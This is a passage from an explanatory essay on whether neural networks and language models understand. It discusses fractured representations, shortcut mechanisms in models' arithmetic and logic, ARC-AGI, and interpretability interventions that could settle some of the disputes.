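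Because the input is only a position, the researchers could display each unit's activity as an image. In the bred network, the left and right halves match from an early layer, and different units handle the outline, the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the last layer, and changing a weight just distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call its representation *fractured*, because separate pieces do what one piece could do, and *entangled*, because pieces that should be independent affect one another.

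The code might be orderly along directions that don't line up with individual units, since a rotated code can be just as orderly as the original. The researchers therefore also examined the main directions of variation and changed the weights in random directions, but the trained network still looked disorderly.

This example separates the two accounts more cleanly than LOOK-UP and EQUATION do, because the picture already shows the output for every position, so no new input could reveal a difference between the networks. If understanding is giving the right outputs, both networks understand the skull equally well. An account based on what is inside the networks favors the bred one, because only it contains the fact that skulls are symmetrical. An ability-based account could still favor the bred network if the relevant abilities include producing other skulls after a small change.

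The idea that large language models resemble the second network is still a hypothesis. Part of the evidence comes from GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-3 could have separate mechanisms for counting stationery and birds, or a single mechanism that the word "geese" disrupts. Kumar and colleagues accept that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models, but argue that the disorder may persist even when the answers are correct, in which case researchers would have to look for it inside the models.

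Reproducing the skull is also an unusual task, because the network trained on every possible input and so gained nothing by finding a general rule. The modular addition network also learned by gradient descent, but with a penalty on large weights, and it learned a compact rule. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that gradient descent always produces the disorder.

### Several mechanisms at once

Large models often contain a general mechanism and several shortcuts for the same task, and use them at the same time. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One mechanism estimates the sum at about 92, and another computes that it ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, while another connects Jordan with basketball.

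Shortcuts can also override a better mechanism. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but other mechanisms respond to its content. As a result, the models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument with sensible premises.

Such models may still understand logic, since people are also worse at judging arguments whose content is implausible. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which larger models resembled people more closely in this respect. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice when a shortcut has misled them and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases, while language models have no comparable central control. They conclude that good answers alone don't justify trusting a model as we would trust a person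 who gave them, because we can't tell which mechanism produced the model's answers.

The mixture also makes the question "Does this model understand addition?" too coarse, because a model may follow a general rule on one sum, combine rough estimates on the next and recall the third from memory. Another study by Merullo and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, suggests that researchers can partly separate these methods. Removing weights that each matter for only a few inputs made the models much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved their logical reasoning.

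### Rules worked out on the spot

Beckmann and Queloz distinguished rules that a model learned in training from rules that it works out on the spot, and considered language models weak at working out the second kind. Their test case was ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles whose solver has to infer an unknown rule, such as "blue pixels fall until they hit a red one", from a few examples.

Suppose a model solved every such puzzle, including ones with rules it had never encountered. On an ability-based account, this would be strong evidence that the system can grasp new rules, because a table of stored answers couldn't do the same. But the model might succeed only with tools and instructions designed for the test. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system on its own from one embedded in such resources. If the model needed them, the perfect score would belong to the combination, which would be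 the S in the claim.

On a model-based account, the score would be evidence of something inside the model but wouldn't show what it is. The score could come from a general method of finding rules or from a very large collection of partial ones.

### What further measurement could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) discusses the general form of the skull networks' problem, in which two representations agree on all observed data but behave differently when someone intervenes. Interventions are therefore the natural way to look for fractured representations in language models. A researcher could take the vector that records the running total while a model counts apples and insert it while the model counts bricks. If the brick total changes accordingly, the two tasks share a mechanism.

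The same method would help explain Potemkin understanding. If a direction for slant rhyme affects both the definition a model gives and the examples it accepts, the model has one representation and applies it badly. If the direction affects only the definition, the model has at least two mechanisms, as Mancoridis and colleagues suspect.

Researchers can also test part of the octopus argument by training a model on text alone, connecting a few of its words to real objects or colours, and checking whether it connects the rest correctly. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study by Patel and Pavlick in which a few such examples were enough for language models to match their internal structure to the real one. If a model passed this test for coconuts, that would show that text had supplied nearly everything except the connection itself.

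Other disputes would remain whatever the results. If a model used one mechanism to count everything correctly, and its vectors matched the world wherever anyone checked, Hinton and Searle would agree on every measurement but still disagree about whether it understands. Hinton would say that it does. Searle would say that the person in the room could carry out the same calculations by hand and understand nothing. The example of the therapist's two patients raises the same problem about history, because examining the therapist's internal state could not tell us whether it had met Alex or Alex B. Records of its conversations could, but we would still have to decide whether the difference matters for understanding. Disputes about experience face a further obstacle, because researchers have no accepted way to measure it.

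Chen and colleagues suggest choosing an account of understanding according to what the system is for. If it is a tool, its performance on new cases may be all we need to know. If scientists want to learn from it how to play chess or how people think, its internal workings matter more. If it serves as a therapist or companion, people may also care about its history and whether it feels anything. People who disagree about what understanding really is can use this approach to agree on which tests to run, though it won't settle their disagreement.
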